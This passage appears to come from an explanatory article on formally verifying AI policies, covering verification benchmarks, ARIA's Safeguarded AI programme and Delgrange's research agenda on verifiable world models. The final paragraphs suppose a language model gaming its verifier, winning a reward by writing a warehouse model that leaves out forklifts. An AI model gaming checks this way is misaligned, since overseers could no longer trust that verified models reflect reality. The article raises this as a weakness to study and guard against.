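The neural network policies that researchers have verified are far simpler than the systems in these proposals. Marzari and colleagues compare verification tools on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, balance a pole on a cart, land a simulated spacecraft or bring an aircraft into formation. The tests check single decisions under sensor noise, not whole runs, yet an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the unsafe inputs of one collision-avoidance network. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds but found only 90.5% of the unsafe region.

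For verifying whole runs, the survey finds no standard benchmarks and identifies scalability as the main obstacle. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are even harder to verify because their attention mechanism violates the piecewise-linear assumptions that verification tools commonly rely on, and because their decisions depend on histories of varying length. The hierarchical methods described earlier handled models with up to a billion states, but those models already had exact descriptions.

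ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which grew out of Dalrymple's plan, has changed direction. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of its thesis, that the original of early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical domains. In June 2025, ARIA was still seeking a single team to lead the programme's machine learning work, known as Technical Area 2, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). Late that year, ARIA shifted its effort from this area towards Technical Area 1, which develops the mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. The programme remains open to new proposals, which ARIA reviews every quarter, but ARIA expects to fund only a small number.

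ARIA said in November 2025 that the programme had to have an effect sooner because AI might change society sooner than expected, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. ARIA also had a precedent in HACMS, a US defence research programme that showed a decade ago that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure.

Software and chips also suit the method better than cities do, because they have designed interfaces and many repeated parts, and engineers can precisely define a fault such as unauthorised access. Success there would make critical systems harder to attack, including for AI. But it would be much weaker evidence for Dalrymple's original plan, because proving that a water plant's software has no security hole doesn't require a model of the town it supplies.

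Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, keeps the more ambitious aim of learning world models that a verifier can analyse. The paper is a research agenda with four parts:

- Agents learn from rewards derived from a formal specification instead of hand-designed ones.
- Verification takes place throughout learning, so that a verifier can reject a risky change to the policy.
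- The agent keeps estimating how far its coarse model differs from reality, and where.
- When something new happens, a language model writes a new world model as a program that a model checker can analyse.

Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot trained in the main corridor. The robot identifies a rarely used shortcut as a good route, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data. Doing so addresses a weakness of the transition loss, which is an average and can miss large errors in rarely visited states. But Delgrange notes that current estimates of such errors are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment.

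If a corridor is blocked, the language model revises the specification and writes a new program, and a model checker such as Storm looks for violations. The language model corrects any violations, and the robot then collects new experience. Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be slow, and errors may grow as the specification and the coarse model drift.

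The loop can also fail if the language model writes both the program and the specification, because the two can agree and both be wrong. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification. The model could then earn the reward by describing a warehouse in which forklifts never appear. Comparing each program with new observations would expose the omission once the robot saw a forklift, but the robot would need a way to gather those observations without driving down the shortcut.
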